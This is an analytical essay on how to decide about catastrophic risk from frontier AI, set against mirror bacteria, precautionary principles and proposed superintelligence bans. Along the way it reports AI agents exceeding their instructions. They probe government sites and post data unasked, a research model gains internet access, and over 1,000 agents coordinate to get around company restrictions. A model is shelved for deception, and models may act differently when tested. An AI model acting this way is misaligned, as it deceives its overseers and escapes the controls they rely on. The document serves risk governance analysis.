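John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" thinks creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Researchers who study dangerous viruses have argued for more than a decade without reaching similar agreement. The evidence about mirror bacteria is no better than the evidence about enhanced viruses, so something else must explain the difference.

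Few people had invested in making mirror bacteria. The two American grants came to less than 1% of the estimated cost of making one, and by 2026 no group was known to be trying. Abandoning the idea closed no laboratories, whereas the US government's 2014 pause on gain-of-function research interrupted projects already under way.

The potential benefits were also small. Adamala and colleagues argue that chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways, so a living mirror cell would add little. People can therefore agree on the decision while disagreeing about the risk. If the sceptic's figure of 1 in 100,000 is right and a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's eight billion people, an escape would cause an expected 8,000 deaths. Even if the chance of an escape were only one in ten, 800 expected deaths would have to be weighed against a somewhat easier way of making some drugs.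 Solar geoengineering might save many lives, so a similar calculation would not settle whether to restrict it.

Finally, a ban on mirror organisms has a recognisable boundary, which is whether the thing being made can reproduce. Mirror drugs are molecules and cannot, so the ban leaves present research on them alone. Officials who try to define dangerous gain-of-function research have no such boundary, because it differs from ordinary microbiology only by degree.

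Researchers agree less about where to draw the line among the steps that lead up to a mirror cell. At the Washington workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome, the structure in a cell that makes proteins, might be a red line. Other participants thought that large technical hurdles would remain even after somebody had made one. Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, and he expects it to speed up drug discovery considerably. A ban on mirror ribosomes would stop this work and give up any benefit to drug discovery.

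## Frontier AI in 2026: what is known and how decisions are made

Biologists can give up mirror bacteria without losing much because nobody has made any, but frontier AI is already in daily use. Every few months, a few companies decide whether to train and release a more capable system. They have a growing record of small harms to learn from, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe.

### What has a record

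Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, lists these harms along with some cyberattacks. According to Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, the report also finds little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

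AI agents, which carry out tasks by browsing the web and running software, have begun to cause incidents without anyone intending harm. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, halted some of its work after a cyberattack linked to its models hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) describes milder cases from the same summer. OpenAI's agents found developer keys for a Department of Education system, though they gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. OpenAI has published six other reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour.

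An insurer would also want to know the exposure, such as how many hours agents had spent online. Without that figure, a rise in reports could mean either that agents misbehave more often or that people use them more.

Companies also test models before release, but those tests have missed problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests.

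No AI system is known to have helped someone start a pandemic, or to have escaped human control and done damage on that scale. Researchers can learn about such a catastrophe from small incidents only if it would come about in a similar way. Reactor engineers could learn from broken pumps because they knew how a pump failure could lead to a melted core, but AI researchers have no equally detailed account of how an agent that exceeds its instructions might lead to a disaster.

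### Asking the experts

The best-known estimates of catastrophic risk from AI come from a 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The group asked different respondents different versions of a question about human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

| Cause of the extinction or loss of power | Median answer | Mean answer |
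|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction through losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. The median estimate for loss of control was nevertheless twice as high. The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. An estimate of expected deaths would be about three times as high using the first row's mean as using its median.

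In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions. The median probability they gave for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The institute later checked the short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the most accurate short-term forecasters disagreed with one another about the long-term risk.

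Respondents in both exercises had not seen agents attack other companies' systems, or AI speed up research at the laboratories that build it. OpenAI described this speed-up in September 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). More recent figures mostly come from individuals and are hard to compare. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He could have meant extinction or something much milder, and he gave no date.

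### Building a number from parts

In 2025 Max Tegmark, who had earlier estimated the risk from colliders, proposed with three colleagues at MIT that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant". This is the probability that a race to build AI more capable than people ends with people losing control of it. They named it after Arthur Compton, whose figure for atmospheric ignition apparently had no calculation behind it.

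Tegmark's group had language models play games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one, and rated the players on the scale used for chess. From the results, they calculated that if the stronger side were 400 points ahead, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in a debate but only 9% of the time in a war game. They put the Compton constant above 90%.

Oversight seems likely to get harder as the gap in ability grows. But the success rate varies more than fivefold between games, and nobody knows which game is most like supervising a real AI system. The estimate also depends on how large the gap would be and whether people would have other safeguards.

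Other researchers model risk by tracing a threat step by step to the harm it causes. Suppose 20 criminal groups a year attempt a certain cyberattack, each has a 1% chance of succeeding without AI, and each success causes $2 billion in damage. The expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × $2 billion, or $400 million a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected loss rises by $800 million, to $1.2 billion a year.

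Researchers can test the success rate directly. In a 2024 RAND study that Carpenter and colleagues describe, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, some of them with help from a language model. The model made little difference. That result is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026, so researchers have to repeat such tests as models improve.

AI may also change the number of people who try, which is harder to measure. Few people both want to make a biological weapon and know how. If AI supplies the knowledge, more people may think an attempt is worthwhile. In the cyberattack example, doubling the number of groups to 40 would double the loss again, to $2.4 billion.

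Engineers calculate the risk of a reactor meltdown in much the same way, and some AI researchers have borrowed their methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two proposals from 2025 that adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation.

Shared causes of failure may be an even bigger problem for AI than they were for reactors. A capable model with the wrong aims, unlike a faulty pump, might search for a way past every safeguard. OpenAI relies on three main safeguards: training models to behave as intended, monitoring what they do, and limiting what they can access. If each failed independently one time in 100, all three would fail together one time in a million. But if one in ten training failures produced a model that could also get past the other two safeguards, all three would fail together about one time in 1,000.

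### Writing the disasters down first

A risk model can include only the disasters that somebody has thought of. In "Dark Speculation", Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to think of more of them and then estimate how much each adds to the risk. They sort events into three groups: observed, imagined but not observed, and unimagined. Writing a scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. If the event then happens, it joins the observed group.

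Their procedure runs in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency adds up the observed and imagined risks.
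5. It publishes the scenario and the new estimate, then starts on another scenario.

In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars during the morning rush. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the city shuts the system down. The account is specific enough for an underwriter to estimate the cost. It also includes several points where somebody could have stopped the attack, such as when the model answered the request or the terrorist got into a laboratory.

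As in ordinary insurance, if underwriters expect an event once in 500 years and estimate the loss at $100 billion, it adds $200 million a year to the expected loss. If an analyst who does not write scenarios has probability π of thinking of this event anyway, the analyst's estimate will be too low by an average of (1 − π) × $200 million a year. With π at one quarter, the average shortfall is $150 million a year.

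Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This is sensible, because someone who spends weeks on a vivid story may come to believe it. Each added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect structured scenarios to calm some fears as well as raise new ones.

They acknowledge that nobody can check an estimated loss against a catastrophe that has not happened. Their model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, so the total is less precise but still right on average. This assumption is generous, because underwriters who have never seen an AI catastrophe could all be wrong in the same direction, as Rasmussen's team was about floods and earthquakes at nuclear plants.

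The level of detail also causes difficulty, because the chance of a nerve agent attack on those particular trains on one morning is close to zero. Underwriters have to decide which similar attacks the scenario represents, and if two scenarios cover some of the same attacks, they count those attacks twice in the total.

The total also omits events that nobody imagined, however many rounds the agency completes. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts may become overconfident after so much work. The Reactor Safety Study was more useful for finding places to intervene than for estimating the total risk, and the same may be true of these scenarios.

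### Thresholds instead of probabilities

AI companies mostly base their safety decisions on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said in advance that they must strengthen safeguards or halt. A threshold depends on what a model can do, which is much easier to test than how likely a catastrophe is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model-evaluation group METR, found that companies' frameworks typically include a commitment to stop development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

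OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical must also have safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

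OpenAI applied the higher threshold in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It acted without waiting for confirmation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by being rewarded for good results. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

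This was a precautionary decision, and it was easier to make because OpenAI had agreed on the threshold beforehand. But a Critical rating does not forbid release, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra by early September. The framework lets the company decide for itself when it has reduced a risk enough, much as NIH judged which of the virus experiments it funded needed closer review.

### The September pause

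OpenAI soon paused again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. News of the pause came out hours after the company disclosed the incidents on government websites. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again in future.

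The pause is evidence that OpenAI will accept some delay for safety, and also evidence about how reliable its safeguards are. OpenAI had spent weeks after the Hugging Face incident isolating its research systems from the internet, and a model still got some access. One failure so soon after that work is not enough to estimate a failure rate reliably, but it makes a very low rate hard to believe.

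By November OpenAI was running its frontier training without a live internet connection. A central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but a person still had to give the order. Under the August procedure, the monitoring system had up to 30 minutes to raise an alert, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work.

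OpenAI made its own confidence the condition for resuming, and outsiders had no way to check it. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 also acted voluntarily, but they held a meeting with journalists present before resuming.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) credits the news to *The Wall Street Journal*, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model also went beyond what people had asked without checking back.

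OpenAI could make this decision without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The model fell short of a standard of behaviour, and customers would have had reason to avoid a deceptive model even if it could never cause a disaster. OpenAI also lost little, because it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

The tests were useful here because the model failed them. A pass would have been weaker evidence, since a model better at deception might have behaved well whenever it was tested.

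### From test results to safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an AI agent that writes software, the main claim might be that it will not secretly sabotage the code. One supporting argument could be that a monitor would catch any attempt, and the evidence could be a test in which researchers planted sabotage and measured how much of it the monitor found.

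Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

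A safety case can also look better than it is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that when companies are in a hurry and AI can write much of a safety case, a good one no longer shows that the people who wrote it understand the system. Under the paper's proposal, the person making the decision would have to show that they can explain the safety case's argument, challenge it, predict what follows from it and revise it. They would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

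Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robot maker that wanted to use an AI agent to write its code. They found that the method changed the system's design as well as the argument for its safety. They have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers. Still, when an argument fails, it is often because nobody involved understood it well enough to find the mistake, and their proposal addresses this problem.

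### What governments require

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks, report to the EU's AI Office, and set a limit in advance on how much risk they will accept. The code leaves them much of the choice about where to set that limit.

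OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the code and a California law on AI transparency. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI also keeps its older framework and says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The newer framework applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold the older one does not use.

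In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would commit to human control of AI, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. President Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers with China, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

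All these arrangements face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but people may be harmed while they wait for better evidence. Xavier proposes reviewing the rules every few months and setting triggers in advance, so that a new capability or a pattern of incidents automatically brings in tighter controls.

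There is little evidence yet on which methods work. The report found little evidence on how well companies' safety frameworks perform in practice. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers and researchers had made comparatively little use of established risk management methods for frontier AI. Most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose models, and some newer safety practices fit badly with older methods or may undermine them.

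### How frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

Frontier AI grows more capable from one model to the next, with no natural stopping point like the one between mirror drugs and mirror bacteria, so companies have to choose where to put a threshold. The last model's safe record is weak evidence about the next model, which may be more dangerous.

Competition makes restraint harder. Brookhaven could have delayed its collider without worrying that a dozen others would start up first. When OpenAI slowed its training in August, Anthropic said it had no need to do the same, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint pause with rival companies. Agreement could be difficult, as Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

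OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Common rules would reduce the disadvantage of being careful, but they would also suit a company that has already paid for extensive monitoring.

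Delay also has an immediate downside. In 1974 recombinant DNA had no customers, so the moratorium took nothing away from the public. People already use AI for medical research, software and everyday work, and each more capable model might do these things better. A pause in training would leave existing models available, so people would miss out only on any extra benefit from the next model for as long as the pause lasted.

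Finally, an AI model may behave differently in a test than in use, because a capable model, unlike a gold nucleus, may be able to tell when it is being tested. OpenAI's monitors partly depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Anthropic's researchers have shown that this reasoning does not always accurately describe a model's goals (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

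## The precautionary approach and what it recommends for frontier AI

OpenAI acted on precaution in August 2026, when it held back training before it knew whether its new model was dangerous. Some politicians and campaigners want governments to go much further and ban companies from building more capable AI. Whether the precautionary approach supports a ban depends on which version of the approach they use.

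### Harm, evidence and response

Most precautionary rules have the same structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a general form from Alan Randall, an economist: if there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, use a remedy more potent than R. Anyone applying the rule has to specify E, T and R.

At the 1992 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro, governments adopted a limited version of the precautionary approach. It says that when a threat is serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for putting off "cost-effective measures". A government that accepts this can no longer use scientific uncertainty as an argument for doing nothing, but it hasn't promised any particular action.

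In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and calls for precautions even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. Sprenger (2012) points out in *Environmental Risk Analysis* that this version demands action. The group also placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

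Defenders of that last clause usually mean that a company must show its product meets a stated standard, though critics often take it to require proof of absolute safety. Toxicologists, for instance, commonly set a limit for people by dividing the dose that test animals tolerate by 100. Moving the burden of proof also gives companies a reason to investigate, since a company that can sell a product until somebody proves harm may prefer not to look. This is a good argument for moving the burden in AI, where developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. But nobody has an equivalent of the factor of 100 for AI, and if no developer could meet the standard, the rule would amount to a ban.

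### When to look only at the worst case

Maximin, which looks only at each option's worst outcome, can give up a large gain to avoid a trivial loss. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), defended the rule only where four conditions hold:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
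3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Mirror bacteria meet these conditions well, mainly because a living mirror cell would add so little to what chemists can already make.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel argues that the conditions make the decision too easy. When they all hold, several rival rules would recommend the same precaution, so such a case gives little guidance about what to do when a condition fails. He is right, and some of the conditions may fail for frontier AI. The list is still useful for finding out what people disagree about.

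### Keeping the response in proportion

Steel's own version starts from the idea that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. The decision-maker then matches the harm, the evidence and the response to one another, using two tests. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

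The rule "ban anything that might possibly cause irreversible harm" fails the consistency test, because almost any ban might possibly cause irreversible harm too. A stricter rule might restrict only activities for which there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm. That rule can justify a ban, provided there is no similar evidence that the ban itself would cause such harm. Steel gives the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of an action that precaution could not justify if no version of the rule recommended it consistently.

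### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a much stricter rule for a narrower set of hazards, those that could cause ruin. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything and cannot play again.

If a small risk of ruin seems acceptable once, it will seem acceptable the next time too. If each trial independently carries a risk p, the chance of at least one disaster in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1% and n at 1,000, that chance is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the number of trials grows. Taleb and colleagues conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

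They add that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is effectively infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it. Anyone proposing an activity with a suspected risk of worldwide, irreversible harm should therefore have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. For activities whose harm stays local, they accept ordinary weighing of harms and benefits. They treat nuclear power on a small scale as a local risk and genetically modified crops as a worldwide one, because the crops can spread and interbreed with wild plants.

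The 63% depends on the trials being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1% chance that the laws of physics would make a certain collider experiment destroy the Earth on its first run, and that otherwise every run is safe. The risk from 1,000 runs is then still 0.1%. The risk per trial can also shrink as people learn. If it starts at 0.1% and halves with each trial, the total stays below 0.2% however many trials there are.

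AI development probably combines these patterns. Each new model may bring its own faults, which adds risk as the formula describes. But if present training methods fail above some level of ability, the first model past that level may determine whether a disaster happens. The risk per model could also rise, and then 63% would be too low. Taleb and colleagues are right that someone who approves one model should think about the whole series, but the formula can't show how dangerous the series is.

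Treating ruin as an infinite loss causes more trouble. Any nonzero chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so a one-in-a-billion risk is rated as bad as an even chance. If stopping an activity also carries a tiny risk of ruin, the calculation no longer favours stopping.

Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this by treating natural risks as practically zero, since life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. They remark that otherwise we would not be here. But that is also the weakness in the record, as it was for colliders, because survivors would see a history without catastrophe whether the danger had been large or small.

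Their rule would also have been hard to relax once in force. In 1974 it would have covered recombinant bacteria, because they can multiply and spread. Biologists lifted most of their own restrictions after testing separate steps towards harm, but those tests never gave them near-certainty about every possible organism.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that a strong version, which demands regulation even when nobody can show that harm is likely, "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so the rule forbids them all. He thinks people miss this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, trust nature too much, and fear whatever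 comes easily to mind.

Sunstein's objection works against a rule that any risk can trigger, but most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe harms. The possible harms from taking a precaution and from forgoing it are also often unequal. The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments risked delaying research, while the experiments themselves seemed to risk an epidemic.

Restricting the rule to severe harms does not exclude fanciful ones, because anyone can invent a story in which a precaution destroys the world. Taleb and colleagues discuss the objection that, by their reasoning, we should act as if the Loch Ness monster existed. They reply that a monster could harm only people at Loch Ness, but that does not address an equally silly story about a worldwide disaster.

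A better reply is to set a plausibility threshold and disregard harms that fall below it. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by criteria such as whether the threat fits with established science, whether it has precedents or analogies, and how simple the explanation is. None of these criteria requires a probability. The threshold would exclude a harm with no known mechanism but include mirror bacteria, because biologists can describe how each step leading to harm might happen.

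Thresholds are crude, because a harm just above the line counts fully and one just below it not at all. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, replace the line with a score from zero to one for how far a possibility belongs on the list. They find that this works with the regret rule, but a weighted form of maximin often violates basic requirements, such as the requirement to ignore possibilities that score zero.

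As Steel points out, a threshold cannot settle a case in which both the activity and the precaution could plausibly do great harm. One way to settle it is to choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and consider everything else only to break ties. This rule gives an answer whenever people can compare the chances. It does not always favour restriction, since it favours building a more capable AI model if the model would prevent more catastrophes, for instance by stopping pandemics, than it would cause.

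*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) extends a proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson that one form of this ranking contradicts a very modest principle. In that form, two options with the same chance of catastrophe are equally acceptable. But if both carry a 1% chance, and the first otherwise usually turns out well while the second usually turns out badly, anyone who wants bad outcomes to be less likely must prefer the first. Using the other outcomes to break ties removes the contradiction.

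Putting the avoidance of catastrophe ahead of every other goal still means refusing even a tiny added risk, whatever the benefit. Suppose halting AI development leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe from all causes, and continuing raises it to 1.0001% but cures most cancers. Someone who puts avoiding catastrophe first must halt. Few people live by such a rule, and it is hard to see why a government should.

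Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a more moderate alternative that gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring good ones. A cautious person might multiply the gain from a better outcome by the square of its probability. In the invented choice between going ahead, a staged trial and holding off, let q be (1 − p)², where p is the chance that the activity is harmful. Going ahead then scores −1,000 + 1,100q, the staged trial −50 + 130q, and holding off zero. Going ahead is best only when p is below about 1.0%, and holding off is best when p is above about 38%. Under plain expected value, these thresholds are 2.1% and 61.5%.

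Buchak thinks that people choosing for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This applies well to AI companies, whose decisions could affect billions of people who have never been asked how much risk they would accept. Buchak's view supports a strong bias towards safety but still allows for the downsides of precautions.

### Should anyone train a much more capable model?

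Gardiner's first condition, a lack of reliable probabilities, clearly holds for a much more capable model. Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from under 1% to more than 90%, but they are estimates of different things, and none is for the risk of a single training run.

The second condition is much harder to meet. A halt would guarantee roughly what existing models already provide, and someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about getting more. One could defend the condition by arguing, as the economist Jonathan Aldred does about precaution generally, that some outcomes are too bad for any gain to outweigh. But that returns to the refusal to trade such outcomes against gains, and people who accept this refusal for a 10% chance of extinction may not accept it for a one-in-a-million chance.

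The third condition requires the cautious option to have an acceptable worst case, and the option it replaces to have an unacceptable one. Human extinction is unacceptable, so the second requirement is easy to meet. The first is harder. If one company stops and less careful rivals continue, the worst case is still extinction, and maximin gives the company no reason to stop. The condition could hold for a worldwide halt that everyone obeyed.

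For the fourth, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an episode in which more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders is campaigning for a ban, but episodes of this kind do make a serious loss of control over AI realistic. They are weaker evidence for extinction, because several further steps would have to follow.

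Gardiner's rule therefore supports a worldwide halt better than a halt by one company, and even then only for people who put little value on the extra benefits. Steel's efficiency test favors a milder measure, such as requiring developers to justify each large training run in advance, if it would work as well. Taleb and colleagues were not writing about AI, but their reasoning would imply stopping until safety was nearly certain, because software can spread worldwide and a loss of control might be permanent.

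### Proposals for a ban

Most advocates of a ban want to stop superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

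Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a stricter regime. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They propose an international treaty under which nobody could own more than a few advanced AI chips without monitoring, and suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Countries would enforce the treaty by destroying a rogue data centre if necessary.

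The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. A new federal agency would monitor frontier models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

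In March 2026 Sanders had introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Unmonitored use of more than a few advanced chips | No fixed condition |
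| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Nothing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Advanced AI development | A regulator with rules and a review process |
| Data centre moratorium bill | Building new data centres | A law protecting the public from AI |

Sanders argues that AI companies have promised to stop if their models become too capable for their safeguards, and have done nothing meaningful to keep those promises. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training weeks earlier. He is more persuasive when he objects that the companies decide for themselves when to stop and resume.

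The bill's definition of superintelligence is a serious weakness. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A court could read "a broad range" narrowly, but companies whose products might be destroyed would want to know beforehand whether the ban covers them. The ban on mirror organisms has a much clearer boundary.

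### The case against a halt

A halt might delay medical treatments. Defenders of precaution sometimes reply that a government's duty to avoid causing harm is stronger than its duty to provide benefits. Steel rejects this as a general defence, because regulation is also a government action, so the harm it causes counts under the same duty. If a ban kept an effective drug from patients for five years, some would die because of the ban.

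A more promising reply is that the same benefit may be available from another source. Taleb and colleagues argue this about golden rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, because people can add the vitamin to food by ordinary means. Similarly, the permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill mainly targets broadly capable systems, so companies could probably keep developing specialised models for designing drugs. Nobody knows how much medical progress would depend on broadly capable systems.

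Uneven compliance is a harder problem. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes two heads of AI companies on slowing down. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. A month later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries slowed down too. If they mean it, competition is preventing a pause that some competitors would accept.

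An American law could bind American companies equally, but not foreign ones. Sanders and Casar propose that the government seek international agreements and use export controls. Until those measures worked, a pause could let developers with weaker safeguards take the lead, and a rule based on avoiding catastrophe might then count against the pause. That risk is smaller if the rivals are far behind or need American chips to catch up.

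A treaty could cover everyone, but enforcing it by attacking data centres might start a war between nuclear powers. Under Steel's consistency test, advocates of the treaty can't dismiss that risk as speculative if they treat speculative evidence about AI as sufficient. They would have to show that the treaty lowers the total risk of catastrophe, which requires the kind of comparison that worst-case rules were supposed to avoid.

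It is also difficult to say when a ban should end. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end when a regulator was ready, whether or not anyone had learned to control more capable models. The Statement on Superintelligence ties the end to scientific consensus about safety, which is a more relevant condition, but a few determined dissenters could delay consensus for decades. Davies and Vinders objected to permanent bans on geoengineering because a permanent ban doesn't allow for new evidence.

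Randall suggests that a precaution should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat, as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA was meant to. A pause in AI training could do both if governments used it to test whether people can monitor and shut down the most capable existing models, and agreed beforehand which results would let training resume. Advocates of a pause would then have to choose a standard that some real system could meet, or admit that they want a permanent ban.

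## The expected-value approach and what it recommends for frontier AI

The expected-value approach compares the total risk of each option, including a ban, and counts benefits as well as dangers. People who have applied it to AI have reached two conclusions that sound contradictory: that governments should spend enormous sums on making AI safe, and that companies should perhaps launch superintelligence fairly soon, even at a high risk of killing everyone.

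### Judging a probability without a count

There are no frequency data on AI catastrophes, so anyone who uses this approach has to estimate their probability by judgment. Defenders argue that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. In the hypothetical choice between going ahead, running a staged trial and holding off, going ahead had the highest expected value only if the chance of harm was below about 2.1%, so someone who goes ahead without estimating the chance is acting as if it were below that. Stating a probability lets other people challenge it and compare it with the evidence.

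We can infer a probability from someone's choice only if they choose by expected value and we know how they value the outcomes. Someone who holds off may think the danger is tiny but refuse any risk of ruin. People can also trust a stated number more than they should, as they did with Compton's three in a million. The approach's defenders are still right that a guess is easier to correct when it is stated openly.

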